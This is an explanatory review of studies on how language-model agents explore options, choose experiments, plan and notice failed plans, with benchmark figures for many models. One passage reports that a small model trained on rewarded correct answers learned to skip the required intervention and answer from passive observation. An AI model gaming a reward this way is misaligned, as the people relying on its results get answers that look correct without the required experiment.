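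Neither invalid responses nor a lack of reasoning about the tests explains this. Models sometimes pressed a blocked button or gave an invalid reply, but excluding those games changed the reductions only to 10.4 points for inference and 3.9 for sampling. The open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned more in the sampling rounds, writing about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, than for the final decision, where it wrote 2,000 to 5,000.

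Training a model to imitate people doesn't necessarily give it their skill at testing. Guiomar and colleagues also tried Centaur, a family of models that other researchers had trained on records of human choices in psychology experiments. These models did hardly better than chance.

### What newer models still get wrong

GPT-5 still had GPT-4's main fault of committing too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model send arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, which answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, and showed it each assistant's record so far. In 30 runs of 50 rounds, GPT-5, GPT-4 and the small Qwen2.5-7B typically settled on one assistant within the first few rounds, in some runs the worse one, and hardly used the other again. UCB mostly favoured the better assistant but kept checking the other.

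The pattern is clear, but it has little effect on the score in this test. Choosing the worse assistant every time gives only five fewer correct answers on average than always choosing the better one. The same habit would lose far more over thousands of rounds or with a larger difference between the options. Fifty rounds are also too few to distinguish 60% accuracy from 50% reliably. Even an agent that used each assistant 25 times would find the worse one ahead in about a fifth of runs.

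*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) also found that models learned slowly and then chose almost mechanically. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, didn't lead to real exploration. Randomness varies the choices but doesn't direct them to the options the agent knows least about. However, one of the two tests is weak evidence that this behavior is harmful, because both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, so sticking to either one didn't reduce the expected reward.

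Reasoning helps models more when each arm's average payoff stays fixed. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) measured how much people and models deliberately sought out uncertain options. With reasoning on, models reached the human level when the averages were fixed but fell short of it when they changed over time. When averages change, an arm that was bad earlier may have since become good, so an agent has to keep checking arms it has already rejected, which the models in the other studies failed to do.

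Language models make similar mistakes in problems with more structure than a bandit. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that explored first and then exploited beat language models in every task and at every limit on the number of tries. In one task, models had to find the highest point of a hidden curve. They often found a small peak early and used most of their remaining tries next to it.

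Only some of the older faults have therefore persisted. GPT-5-mini can identify the best arm from a raw history, which GPT-4 could not do reliably, and copying frequent actions was already rare in the largest Gemma 2 model. But GPT-5 still commits to an arm too early, and misleading names can still cause this in some models from 2025 and 2026. None of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from simulated laboratory work. Karim and Keon (2026) found in *Explore or Confirm?* that some recent models spent most of their measurements retesting known candidates, while Gemini 3.1 Pro retested too little.

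## Choosing experiments

A chemist who wants the best yield from a reaction faces a bandit problem with too many arms to try each one once, as the bandit rules require. Four bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the catalyst and adjust its behaviour), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures make 1,728 combinations, and the budget may cover only 50 tests. But similar conditions tend to give similar yields, so each test also provides evidence about similar untested combinations.

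Unlike a person, who answers in words and can explain them, an experiment returns a number that would come out slightly different on a second run. The agent has to work out by itself what the number implies. Each experiment also takes hours or costs money, so the agent can run only a few.

### Bayesian optimisation

The standard statistical method for this problem is Bayesian optimisation. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) recommends it when each test is expensive and the budget allows at most a few hundred. It works in a loop:

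1. Test a few candidates, often picked at random.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. The usual choice, a Gaussian process, gives every untested candidate a predicted result μ and a standard deviation σ. It assumes that similar candidates give similar results, so σ is small near past tests and large far from them.
3. Score every candidate with an acquisition function, a formula that combines μ and σ.
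4. Test the candidate with the highest score, or a batch of high scorers.
5. Refit the model with the new results and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. If f* is the best result so far, the expected improvement of a candidate is

EI = (μ − f*) × Φ(Z) + σ × φ(Z), with Z = (μ − f*) / σ

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at Z and Φ is the area under it to the left of Z. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Candidate A resembles past tests, and the model predicts 72% with a standard deviation of 2. Candidate B is unlike anything tested, and the model predicts 65% with a standard deviation of 15.

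A: 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17

B: −5 × 0.369 + 15 × 0.377 = 3.81

B's expected yield is lower than the yield the chemist already has, but the program tests B because B has a fair chance of yielding much more. The upper-confidence-bound rule, with a multiple of σ as the bonus, would usually select B too.

Chemists often vary one factor at a time. According to *Synergizing Chemical and AI Communities for Advancing Laboratories of the Future*, this is inefficient when there are many factors, and it misses interactions between them, such as a ligand that works well only in one solvent.

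### Five models and seven datasets

In September 2026, Akke and colleagues used language models to carry out steps 2 to 4. They took seven published datasets from chemistry and biology, covering reaction conditions, proteins, short peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts. Each dataset had measured results for most or all of its combinations, so a program could look up the outcome of any test. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 each had ten rounds and 30 to 100 tests in total. In every round, the model received all the results so far and proposed the next batch of tests.

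Three versions of the prompt separated what a model remembers from how well it searches:

- The default prompt named the reaction and every ingredient and described the ingredients' chemical properties.
- The alias prompt kept the properties but replaced most names with labels such as "ligand_1".
- The blind prompt removed the chemistry altogether. The model had to find the best combination of unrelated words, such as "Lamborghini", "birch" and "bird".

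The language models ran without reasoning, with reasoning, or as agents that could also query the statistical model they were being compared with. The score depended on how quickly a run found good candidates, and was scaled so that random choice scored 0 and the best statistical method on that dataset scored 1.

No configuration reached 1 on average. With reasoning, the average lay between 0.66 and 0.82 under the default prompt and between 0.63 and 0.77 under the blind one (95% intervals), so even without chemical information the models closed most of the gap between random choice and the best statistical method for each dataset. That benchmark is strict, but no configuration clearly beat the average of the statistical methods either. The models did win on two datasets, the solar-cell molecules and the peptides.

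Chemical knowledge helped about as much as one extra batch of tests, though the interval for this estimate includes zero. It sometimes did harm. In one reaction, the best ligand is the obscure CgMe-PPh, while the best-known ligand for reactions of this kind is X-Phos. Under the default prompt, GPT-5.4 used X-Phos in 63.3% of its tests and CgMe-PPh in 5.6%. It noted that CgMe-PPh might be worth exploring, but also called it "unknown, high risk". Under the blind prompt, which hid both names, it used X-Phos in 12.3% of its tests and CgMe-PPh in 48.5%. This resembles the bandit problem with misleading names, except that here the name carries real information that doesn't help.

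On an eighth dataset, of 192 perovskites, all five models proposed one of the three best candidates in their first batch, before seeing any results. They stopped doing so when the prompts left out the names. The models had evidently memorised the answers, so Akke and colleagues left the dataset out of the main results.

### Staying close to past trials

Akke and colleagues applied the martingale test described earlier and found that the models over-reacted to new results with every prompt and on every dataset where they could measure beliefs. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first batch as after later ones. The researchers first used a judge model to identify beliefs from the models' reasoning. They then inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose and found the same pattern. This second check is weaker than it looks, because an agent can switch to new ingredients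 without having changed its mind about the old ones. Both measures also treat each ingredient separately, so they miss a belief such as "this ligand works, but only when hot".

Although the models over-reacted to the data, they explored little. They favoured candidates whose results the statistical model could already predict well, and reasoning made this worse. With reasoning on, their proposals stayed closer to past trials than those of every statistical rule except one, which changes only a single ingredient of the best candidate so far.

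Yet the models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces. When a model wrote that an ingredient was worth exploring, its next batch included that ingredient roughly three quarters of the time, compared with about 15% for ingredients it advised against. But a stronger stated intention to explore did not lead to tests that were further from past trials or used rarer ingredients.

A model may "explore" by putting an untried solvent into its best recipe, which would reconcile these findings. The other four components stay the same, so the test reveals little about the rest of the 1,728 combinations.

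Two experiments support Akke and colleagues' view that the models lack the skill to explore rather than the intention. Telling the model to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty barely changed the exploration measures. Giving it a tool that reports each candidate's uncertainty moved its choices about halfway towards those of the statistical methods that seek out uncertainty. The researchers tried only one such instruction, so a better one might work. But their explanation fits the large effect that "Make sure to explore" had in the three-option bandits. A model can see which of three options it has neglected, whereas with 1,728 candidates it has to calculate which ones it is most uncertain about.

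Seeing past results in the prompt seems to make the models explore less. When Akke and colleagues removed these results from the agent's prompt, so that it could learn from them only through the tool, its preference for uncertain candidates rose to about the level of Thompson sampling. Its stated intention to explore also predicted its choices better. They had removed the tool's filters at the same time, but a separate comparison with two of the models showed that the change came from removing the past results. Some of the change may still have occurred only because an agent that cannot see the data has little choice but to follow the tool.

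More exploration did not clearly improve the score. With only ten rounds, searching near the best result so far can be reasonable, as greedy play was in the shortest bandit tests. The models' tendency to stay close to past trials is well documented, but it is uncertain whether it lowered their scores in these experiments.

### When the agent can write its own code

The agents in that study could query a fixed tool but could not write programs. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) removed this limit in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*. They compared how DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performed when it named the next candidate directly and when it worked in a harness that let it run Python before each test. The tasks were to optimize mathematical test functions, tune the settings of machine-learning programs and databases, and design chip layouts and molecules.

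The coding agent scored higher than direct proposals in all five areas, by 30% on average, and higher than the best numerical optimiser in four. The exception was database tuning, where it scored 0.525 and the best optimiser scored 0.660. On the test functions, it scored 0.661, against 0.592 for the best optimiser and 0.460 for direct proposals. The prompt gave the variables in these functions no meaning, so the agent's advantage is very unlikely to come from knowledge of the subject. Direct proposals beat the optimisers at tuning machine-learning programs, where the model's training data probably included a lot about which settings work.

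*Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) also found that a plain model does poorly on such functions. The open model gpt-oss-120b had 50 tries at functions of five variables. It covered 12% of the search space, compared with 41% for a standard evolutionary optimiser, and won 11 of 48 comparisons. With twice as many tries, the model covered 17% and the optimiser 66%, and the model won only 9 comparisons.

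Giving the coding agent a ready-made optimiser did not consistently help. Its average score across eight tasks was 0.574 with a Gaussian process that suggested candidates and 0.589 without one. Akke and colleagues also found that their tool did not reliably raise scores. Being able to write an analysis for the problem at hand seems to matter more than having a standard one, though no study has directly compared the two on the biochemical datasets.

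Akke and colleagues recommend keeping a model's background knowledge separate from the choice of experiment. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *LABO*, do this by using language-model predictions to survey the whole search space and saving real experiments for regions where uncertainty is high. They report better results than existing methods with the same number of experiments.

### Testing choice separately from analysis

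An agent can fail at a laboratory task because it chose the wrong experiments or misinterpreted the results. If the task has a shortcut, it can also succeed without choosing or interpreting experiments well. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) is designed to control for these possibilities with 27 families of computer-generated tasks, ranging from finding a counterfeit coin to working out the steps of a chemical reaction. The agent runs experiments within a budget and gives a final answer, which a program checks against the hidden truth. Every prompt includes the complete scoring rule.

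In the easiest version of group testing, one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent may test a mixture of any samples, and the result is positive if the mixture includes the contaminated one. With only five tests, the agent has to halve the candidates every time.

Before admitting any of the 178 difficulty levels, Lorup had scripted programs play 64 practice versions of it. A level qualified only if

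- an ideal agent solved at least 75%,
- the best plausible program that doesn't reason from the evidence, for instance one that probes in a fixed order, solved at most 25%, and
- every known shortcut, such as always measuring at the two safety limits, solved at most 35%.

Another program runs a fixed list of all the allowed experiments and then applies the ideal agent's analysis to the readings. If it solves a family's tasks, the choice of experiments hardly matters and the difficulty lies in the analysis. It solved 98–100% of the standard-level tasks in a family about telling reaction mechanisms apart. It solved only 2–28% in a family about discovering a hidden rule for triples of numbers, where the agent has to choose its experiments well. It solved 45–56% in a family about reaction networks, which requires both choosing experiments well and analyzing the results.

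A task family that requires good choices is not necessarily hard for language models. The fixed list was enough to solve only 5–17% of gene-knockout network tasks, yet DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 84–100% of the harder single questions in that family. It solved at most 8% in the hidden-rule family.

### Thinking budgets and long campaigns

The 15 most central families also have a harder tier. Half of it is single questions with more possibilities or an extra step of inference. The other half is campaigns, in which the agent answers three, five, or eight or more questions about one hidden system on a shared budget and must get all of them right. Lorup ran 84 of these tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at two settings and with GPT-6.1 Sol.

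| Tasks | Number | DeepSeek, up to 16,384 tokens per step | DeepSeek, maximum effort, up to 393,216 tokens | GPT-6.1 Sol | Ideal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder single questions | 42 | 19 | 29 | 37 | 38 |
| Campaigns of three or five stages | 28 | 11 | 21 | 26 | 28 |
| Campaigns of eight or more stages | 14 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| All | 84 | 32 | 57 | 71 | 79 |

A larger thinking budget closed more than half of DeepSeek's gap to the ideal agent. At the lower setting, the model hit its token limit on 27% of steps across the whole harder tier and had to act on unfinished reasoning. The score of 32 out of 84 therefore reflects the limit as much as the model's ability to experiment. Lorup had also adjusted this tier's difficulty based on DeepSeek's results at that setting, which biases those results downwards.

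The longest campaigns remain hard for every model. They test memory as well as experimentation, because the agent is shown only recent results, though it can record others in a notebook. In group testing, DeepSeek at the lower setting solved 96% of the five-stage campaigns but only 6% of the eight-stage ones, in which older results are no longer shown.

GPT-6.1 Sol showed the same weakness in even longer trial campaigns of 12 to 20 stages. In an audit of 32 failures, it had used its entire experiment budget every time, partly to rediscover facts it had forgotten. In 29 of those failures, it had left space in the notebook unused. It did better when Lorup made a single question harder by adding a drifting instrument or false test results, solving 7 or 8 out of 8 tasks.

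This looks like the reverse of Akke and colleagues' finding that their agents explored more when the history was gone. But their tool still held all the data, whereas in the long campaigns the agent loses any result it doesn't write down. A harness that stores every result outside the prompt and lets the agent look it up might avoid both problems, but neither study tried this.

### Training small models to experiment

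Lorup designed the easier levels mainly for training small models. A version of Qwen3.5-9B played these levels repeatedly, then trained on its own successful runs and some from larger models. Its success rate rose from 9.0% to 14.8% on the 12 central families it had practised and from 8.3% to 16.7% on three it had not. Part of the improvement was better formatting. In group testing, where success rose from 33% to 80%, 59% of the untrained model's runs had ended with replies the program could not accept as actions. The model barely improved on families where it never succeeded at first, because there were no successful runs to learn from.

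Rewarding correct answers did not always teach the model to run the necessary experiment. In one family of tasks, the agent has to estimate the combined effect of two causes, which it should measure by intervening on the system. After training, the model answered without intervening in 19 of 24 runs, up from 5 of 23, while its success rate barely changed. Estimates from passive observation are sometimes close enough to count as correct, so some of the training runs may have skipped the experiment. Lorup recommends also checking that a run contains the necessary experiment before training on it.

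Reinforcement learning, which also uses failed attempts, had a larger effect on a narrower task. The model had to judge a claimed treatment effect from a laboratory's data, then plan and analyse a replication. Its success rate on new cases rose from 22.1% to 72.1%, compared with 44.6% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash under the same tight token limits. But with more tokens, DeepSeek still scored 84.9% on a broader test of laboratory data analysis, against 60.5% for the small model. The small model's gain on that broader test came from finishing more answers within the limit. Its accuracy stayed at about 64% on questions it answered both before and after training. These figures come from a single training run.

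### Searching, inspecting and testing with a robot

In a physical setting, an experiment can mean opening a drawer or turning a cup over. *RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave five models control of a simulated robot arm on wheels in a kitchen. At each step, the model received camera images and chose a movement, for up to 200 steps. In each of the ten tasks, the robot had to uncover something by searching (for objects in closed cupboards), inspecting (labels under mugs) or testing (which parcel is odd, using a balance). When the model decided it was done, it had the robot press a button.

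GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 23.2% of 500 attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 13.8%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 12.2%, Claude Fable 5.1 in 11.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 2.0%. Without the easiest task, a box locked by sliding bolts, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 15.1%. No model completed the task of searching a dark kitchen with a lamp.

To find out whether clumsy movements caused the failures, Liu and colleagues tested the movements separately and told the models whatever they would otherwise have had to discover. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded 80% of the time, Opus 5.5 81% and GPT-6.1 Sol 72%. These rates alone don't settle the question, because a task requires many movements in a row. If ten movements each succeed 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

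The researchers therefore traced each failure of these three models to its first uncorrected error. Missing evidence came first in 43–46% of failures, a wrong decision despite sufficient evidence in 23–31%, a failed movement in 18–21%, and unintended disturbance of the scene in 7–13%. Counting only the first error may hide movements that would have failed later, so better exploration would not recover all the failed attempts.

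In 27–29% of failures, a needed object was still inside a drawer, box or other hiding place that the robot had never opened, though the place had typically appeared in the camera images at least five times. In the parcel task, 71–84% of the wrong parcels went into the box before the weighings could have shown whether they were odd. The step limit explains some of this. GPT-6.1 Sol ran out of steps in 19% of its failures, but Opus 5.5 did so in only 1%.

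Physical tests can also disturb the objects being tested. Some mugs held small balls, which spilled when a model tilted the mug to read its label. Each scene included an empty bowl for the balls, but the models used it in only 2 to 8 of 50 attempts. Across this task and a similar one, four of 38 attempts to recover a loose ball succeeded.

The locked box gives the cleanest test of learning by trial and error, because Liu and colleagues could hide the bolts under a cover without changing the puzzle. With the bolts visible, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both opened 94.4% of the boxes. With the cover on, they had to pull bolts and see what moved. GPT-6 Astra took about 40% more steps and still opened 96.4%, while Opus 5.5 opened only 36.8%. In about half of its failures, Opus 5.5 pulled the same blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan.

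## Planning ahead and changing the plan

An agent that knows the rules can compute its whole sequence of actions before it starts, as a navigation app does with a route. If that takes too much computation, or if the right choice depends on something it will learn on the way, it can look a few steps ahead, act and look again. The program that helped play Battleship looked only one shot ahead. When an observation contradicts the plan, the agent has to replan from where it is. The kitchen robot that kept pulling the same blocked bolt didn't do this, and stuck to its plan after the plan had stopped working.

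### A first move that keeps options open

Suppose someone has to leave a burning building with three exits. Fire has blocked exactly one of them, and each is equally likely to be blocked. The west exit is 8 steps away. A junction is 4 steps away in the other direction, and from there the north exit is 5 steps further and the south exit is 6. The person can see from the junction whether the north exit is open, but can't see the west exit until they reach it.

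| Plan | Steps if the first exit is open | Steps if it is blocked | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the west exit | 8 | 8 + 8 + 9 = 25 | 13.7 |
| Go to the north exit without looking | 9 | 9 + 5 + 6 = 20 | 12.7 |
| Go to the junction, look, then choose | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |

Heading for the nearest exit is the worst choice. Walking to the junction is best because the person can still choose between two exits when the information arrives. Looking saves 3.3 steps on average, which is the value of that information.

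The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses this in general. The value V of a belief b is

V(b) = max over a of [R(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) × V(b after a and o)]

where R is the immediate reward, here −1 for each step. V appears on both sides, so the agent has to consider every action, every observation that might follow it, every action after that, and so on. With four actions and two possible observations per step, looking ten steps ahead means checking 8¹⁰, or about a billion, branches. An agent that looks less far ahead has to estimate the rest. If it looks three steps ahead in the burning building and estimates the rest by the distance to the nearest exit, it goes west.

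### Planning with known rules

Language models can now plan, although until about 2024 they failed at even simple planning problems and several influential studies concluded that they could not plan. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), since updated to include newer models, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on 360 new problems based on the 2023 International Planning Competition. The problems came from eight domains, including stacking blocks, operating lifts and pushing boxes around a grid. Each prompt described the problem in a formal language that states what every action requires and what it changes. The models had no tools. A program checked their plans and accepted any valid one, however long.

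The researchers also replaced every name with a random string, so that the model could no longer use words like "drive" or "truck" as hints. This makes no difference to classical planners, the specialised search programs that usually solve such problems.

| Planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
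| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard classical planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems overall than the best classical planner, but its lead depends on the mix of domains. It did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In one such domain it solved all 45 problems, while the classical planner solved 38. In a domain about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and the classical planner solved 34. Some of the models' valid plans were very long, including one by GPT-5 with 1,729 steps.

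Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, even with random names, so it could have drawn on solutions from its training data. But with random names it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition does not explain why it did so well without meaningful names.

Classical planners still use far less computation than language models, typically solving a problem within seconds on one processor core. Corrêa and colleagues also note that classical planners remain well ahead when the task is to find the shortest plan.

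Spatial puzzles are harder for current models. *MindTopo* (2026) tests topological problems, which concern how things connect rather than their size or exact shape. GPT-6 Astra averaged 49.8% on the planning tasks and 59.5% on the reasoning tasks. At the easiest level it did better on planning (81.9%) than on reasoning (76.3%), so its planning fell behind its reasoning only as the problems got harder. People scored 99.9% on the easy planning tasks.

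### Planning everything first or one action at a time

A model that can write a valid plan may still do badly when it has to act. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two ways. In one, the model wrote the whole plan in advance. In the other, it acted step by step and could inspect the current state at any time, but a single illegal action ended the run.

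GPT-4o had the best results in both settings, solving 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a plan in advance and 40% when it acted in the environment. An acting agent could have written the same plan and carried it out within its call limit, so the environment did not cause the drop. Agents inspected the state before only 7% of their actions, but this can't fully explain the drop, because a model that plans in advance never inspects anything. The researchers suspect that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan. Acting agents also had to request the rules of the task, so some of their illegal actions may have broken rules they had never read.

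Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. They made the opposite mistake, giving up on a solvable task, only once in 1,440 attempts. The researchers chose four old models with no reasoning mode to test prompting methods designed for such models.

A separate planning step seems to matter less for newer models. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), models from the GPT-6 generation controlled a robot arm. An extra call that divided the task into subtasks before the robot moved took more time and brought no improvement, probably because the models already plan while reasoning. Removing past observations also made little difference. This is plausible for a robot that can see most of what it needs in the current camera image, but it would not hold for tasks like the long laboratory campaigns, where old results were essential.

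### Hazards that move

So far, the environment has changed only when the agent acted. *FD-Bench* (Zhu, Zheng and Jin, 2025) tests models in a burning room represented as a grid, where the fire spreads and obstacles move on their own. In one example, the shortest way out takes 8 steps, but the fire spreads by one square every two rounds and reaches that route before the agent can get through. The shortest safe route takes 10 steps, and the agent has to choose it before the fire gets there.

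The benchmark has 500 scenarios. The model sees the first six rounds and then answers questions in three stages:

1. Identify the moving elements, pick out those that matter for the escape and work out how they move. Some, such as scurrying rats, are irrelevant.
2. Predict where the elements will be over the next rounds.
3. Choose a route based on the prediction.

The prompt at each stage includes the correct answers to earlier stages, so an early mistake does not lower later scores. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 scored 90% at identifying the relevant elements and 77% at working out simple movement patterns, but only 21% at working out how the fire spread. Its predictions of the fire were 38% accurate. Even with correct predictions in the prompt, it found a safe route in only 13% of scenarios.

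The last figure suggests that prediction was not the main difficulty. When GPT-4 had to do all three stages itself, it succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios, so being given the correct answers to the first two added less than 5 percentage points. When the fire and obstacles stood still, it found a route 75% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's success rate similarly fell from 81% to 12% when they moved. The other six models almost always failed even when nothing moved, so their results can't show the effect of movement.

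Zhu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which the moving elements changed the length of the shortest route, so a planner that ignores the fire does much worse than it would in randomly chosen rooms. A prompt that led GPT-4 through the three stages raised its success rate from 8.8% to 13.4% on the easiest scenarios and from 1.0% to 1.2% on the hardest. Current reasoning models would probably do far better, given their results on formal planning problems, but those problems did not include hazards that move on their own.

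### Rewards and rules that switch

A change is harder to handle when the agent cannot see it. Suppose one arm of a bandit has paid out 80% of the time over 50 pulls, and another pays 50%. The first arm then drops to 20% without warning. After n more pulls its overall average is

(40 + 0.2n) / (50 + n)

which stays above 0.5 until n reaches 50. An agent that relies on the overall average will therefore typically pull the wrong arm about 50 times before it switches. If it averages only the last 10 pulls, it typically switches after about six, but an average of 10 pulls is noisy and will sometimes make it leave a good arm. Neither average helps if an arm that the agent has stopped pulling improves, because only another pull can reveal that.

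*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on hidden rules that change. An agent handles a series of cases in a field such as finance or healthcare and picks one of four responses, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines which is best. Before each batch of cases, the agent can invent test cases and see how well each response would do. At some point, one factor in the rule is replaced and another starts to work in the opposite direction. The agent isn't told about the change, but its results get worse.

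The score is 0 for random choice and 100 for always choosing the best response. Recognition of the change measures how well the model's descriptions of the rule before and after match the actual change.

| Model | Score | Recognition of the change | Test cases per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7% | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6% | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5% | 113 |
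| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0% | 23 |

Models that recognised the rule change better also scored higher, but some correlation is inevitable because a model that never learned the first rule cannot identify how it changed. The number of test cases a model tried predicted its score less well. DeepSeek tried the most, and after the change it repeated more of its old tests than the two models that scored higher.

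When Wang and colleagues kept the rule fixed, scores rose by 6.2 points on average and by 14.7 for DeepSeek, while GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from failing to learn the rule in the first place. The harness normally removes finished cases from the agent's view. When they stayed visible, evidence built up without any effort by the agent, and scores rose by 9.4 points on average.

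### Testing an assumption before relying on it

An agent can also look for trouble before its results get worse. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, built a harness called InfoSeeker that makes a model check its assumptions before it plans. The harness repeats five steps until the task succeeds or the agent has used 100 actions:

1. The model plans actions whose only purpose is to test how the environment behaves.
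2. The harness carries them out.
3. The model summarises what the results reveal.
4. It writes or revises a plan for the task.
5. The harness carries out that plan and returns the outcome.

In one task, a robot arm has a faulty controller that shifts every movement by the same amount. If a command to go to (2, 3) takes the arm to (3, 3), the model can subtract 1 from the first coordinate of every later command. An agent that assumes the controller works may treat its route as the problem and keep planning new ones, but the same shift will affect them all.

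With Gemini 2.0 Flash, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of runs with the faulty arm, while the best of four other planning methods succeeded in 6%. With GPT-4o, the figures were 22% and 12%. InfoSeeker also helped both models drive a robot whose controls were reversed, with success rates of 46% for Gemini and 44% for GPT-4o, compared with 18% and 8% for the best alternatives. When the controls worked normally, InfoSeeker's tests did little harm. But GPT-4o did worse with InfoSeeker when the agent had to build several stacks of blocks without knowing whether it was already holding one, succeeding in 26% of runs compared with 50% for the best alternative.

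Telling the other methods that the environment might be uncertain was much less effective than using InfoSeeker. On a simpler stacking task, the best of them reached 28% with this warning, compared with 62% for InfoSeeker. InfoSeeker always makes the model plan a test, whereas a warning leaves the model to decide whether to run one. Both models are old. A current reasoning model might test a faulty controller unprompted, but the repeated pulls on the blocked bolt show that even recent models don't always do so.

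Other kinds of extra reasoning steps are less dependable. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models on Dynamic Tasks* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) tested three techniques on four small or medium-sized open models playing simple games. With reflection, the model commented on its past moves after every turn. With rule mutation, it changed one item in a list of advice after each game and kept the change if the next score was higher. With lookahead, it simulated sequences of up to three moves and played the first move of the best one. The table gives the lowest, middle and highest scores from three runs.

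| Game and model | No technique | Reflection and rule mutation | Reflection and lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit, Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9, 41.7, 41.9 | 39, 44, 44 | 34, 40, 48 |
| Rock paper scissors, Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6, 22.2, 25.1 | 15, 29, 30 | 27, 30, 37 |
| Rock paper scissors, Mistral Nemo 12B | 16.4, 16.5, 19.1 | 15, 18, 26 | 10, 11, 33 |
| Messenger, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, −1, 1 |

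In Messenger, the player must deliver a message while avoiding an enemy. Lookahead made Llama so cautious that it took long detours and ran out of moves, yet its best run with lookahead scored far higher than any run with no technique. In the bandit game, reflection produced advice not to use the same machine too often, so a smaller Llama model kept returning to the worse machine instead of exploring too little, as models usually do.

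The variation may be smaller than it looks. Each score should be an average over up to 20 games, but most scores for the combined techniques are whole numbers, which may mean they came from single games. If so, part of the spread is luck. Either way, one successful run with a new prompt is weak evidence that the prompt helps.

### Noticing that a plan has failed

A plan implies what the agent should observe at each step. If the agent observes something else, the cause may be bad luck, a mistake in carrying out the action or a false assumption. The agent can use Bayes' rule to weigh these explanations. Suppose it is 95% sure that an assumption behind its plan is correct. Each step works 90% of the time if the assumption is correct and 30% of the time if it is false, so a false assumption makes failure seven times as likely. After one failure, the agent should still be 73% sure of the assumption,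 so trying again is reasonable. After two failures, it should be only 28% sure and should reconsider the plan.

An agent can change its plan after a failure only if the failure is visible. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, collected 2,518 runs by agents that fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed scientific data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. After its first mistake, an agent failed to complete the task in 69.5% of runs and never acknowledged the mistake in 38.5%. When it did notice, an error message had usually alerted it, and it noticed without such an alert in only about one run in seven.

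Feedback from the environment mattered more than noticing mistakes. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of those tasks, because failing tests showed them what to fix. Terminal agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. In 84% of the failed runs in these two areas, the last step looked correct, so the end of the run didn't reveal the failure.

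Rahman and colleagues then had six models read completed runs, judge whether each contained a mistake and identify the first one. F1 combines the share of flagged runs that had failed with the share of failed runs that the model flagged. The last row shows the score a judge would get by calling every run a failure, calculated from the number of failed runs.

| Judge | Failure detected (F1), software | Exact step found, software | Failure detected (F1), terminal | Exact step found, terminal |
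|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.9 | 21.9% | 87.2 | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1 | 26.8% | 88.1 | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 12.1% | 87.8 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 65.0 | 19.1% | 82.4 | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9 | 17.9% | 85.2 | 27.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8 | 7.2% | 88.2 | 24.6% |
| Calling every run a failure | 67.5 | – | 85.7 | – |

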